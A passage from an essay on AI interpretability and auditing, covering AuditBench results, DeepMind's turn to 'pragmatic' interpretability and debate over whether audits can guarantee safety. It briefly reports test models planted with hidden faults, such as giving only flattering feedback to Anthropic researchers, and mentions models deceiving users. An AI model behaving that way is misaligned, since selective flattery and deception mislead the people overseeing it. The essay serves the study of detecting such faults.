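That improvement is useful but gives little assurance. The 58% figure is the best average in *AuditBench*, where the agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. The one-in-ten rate and the absence of false alarms are invented. Nobody knows how often an audit of a real model would miss a fault, and a model with a new kind of fault may be unlike any that auditors have practiced on.

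Repeating the audit helps only if the misses are independent. If a tool can't detect a certain kind of behavior, running it again won't help. In *AuditBench*, for example, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. Having the model generate the user's side of the conversation did help, because it produced users who worked at Anthropic.

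Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in 2025 that he hoped interpretability would reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. That would be a great achievement, but a model with a clean result could still have a problem that the method misses. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, as saying that models are too messy for researchers to understand well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

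Detecting misalignment can be very useful even without a guarantee that a model is safe. *Returning to ARC*, a post about rejoining the Alignment Research Center, calls detection important partly because evidence of misalignment could motivate people to fix it or provide a basis for regulation. Similarly, finding a crack in an elevator's brake is useful even if the engineer can't promise that the rest of the elevator is sound. But the owner would be wrong to treat the absence of further reports as proof that the elevator is safe.

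### Complete accounts or useful ones?

Researchers disagree about how to respond. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized the field more harshly in their 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, than DeepMind's team did that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The DeepMind team gave up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal, citing disappointing progress, persistent approximation errors, and the tendency of networks to compensate when researchers switch off a part. It also noted that today's important behaviors often involve agents that use tools and reason at length, and that most existing methods handle these badly. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin writes that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead."

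The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and tries the simplest methods first, including asking the model or reading its written reasoning. It measures progress on concrete tasks, some of which test understanding. For instance, a researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives someone might have to find the smallest change to the prompt that stops the deception. Lee and See's idea implies much the same test, and a researcher can pass it with a very incomplete account of the model.

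In the replies to the DeepMind post, one longtime skeptic thanked Nanda for changing course openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable." Another commenter thought the team was making a mistake, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and might never have found them if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Someone else answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects on more practical grounds. It argues that research that looks inside models takes a lot of resources, and if it has to beat methods that need few resources on every task, the work that survives will be whatever improved the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

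In 2026, Anthropic's team also moved away from complete accounts, though for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey emphasizes how much current safety work needs internal evidence, both because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down and because real incidents need explaining. One of the team's aims is still to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, and it is looking for descriptions of what models do at several levels of abstraction.

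Others still hope to understand whole networks. If the Alignment Research Center's estimates from weights worked on trained models, they would predict rare failures without anyone reading a circuit. Cammarata thinks neurons are mostly understandable after all, and describes an improved image model as "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand." Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits, and to have AI agents test each explanation with experiments on a very large scale. These experiments could give the ambitious approach the kind of feedback that DeepMind's team found missing, if the agents write down each explanation's predictions before testing it.
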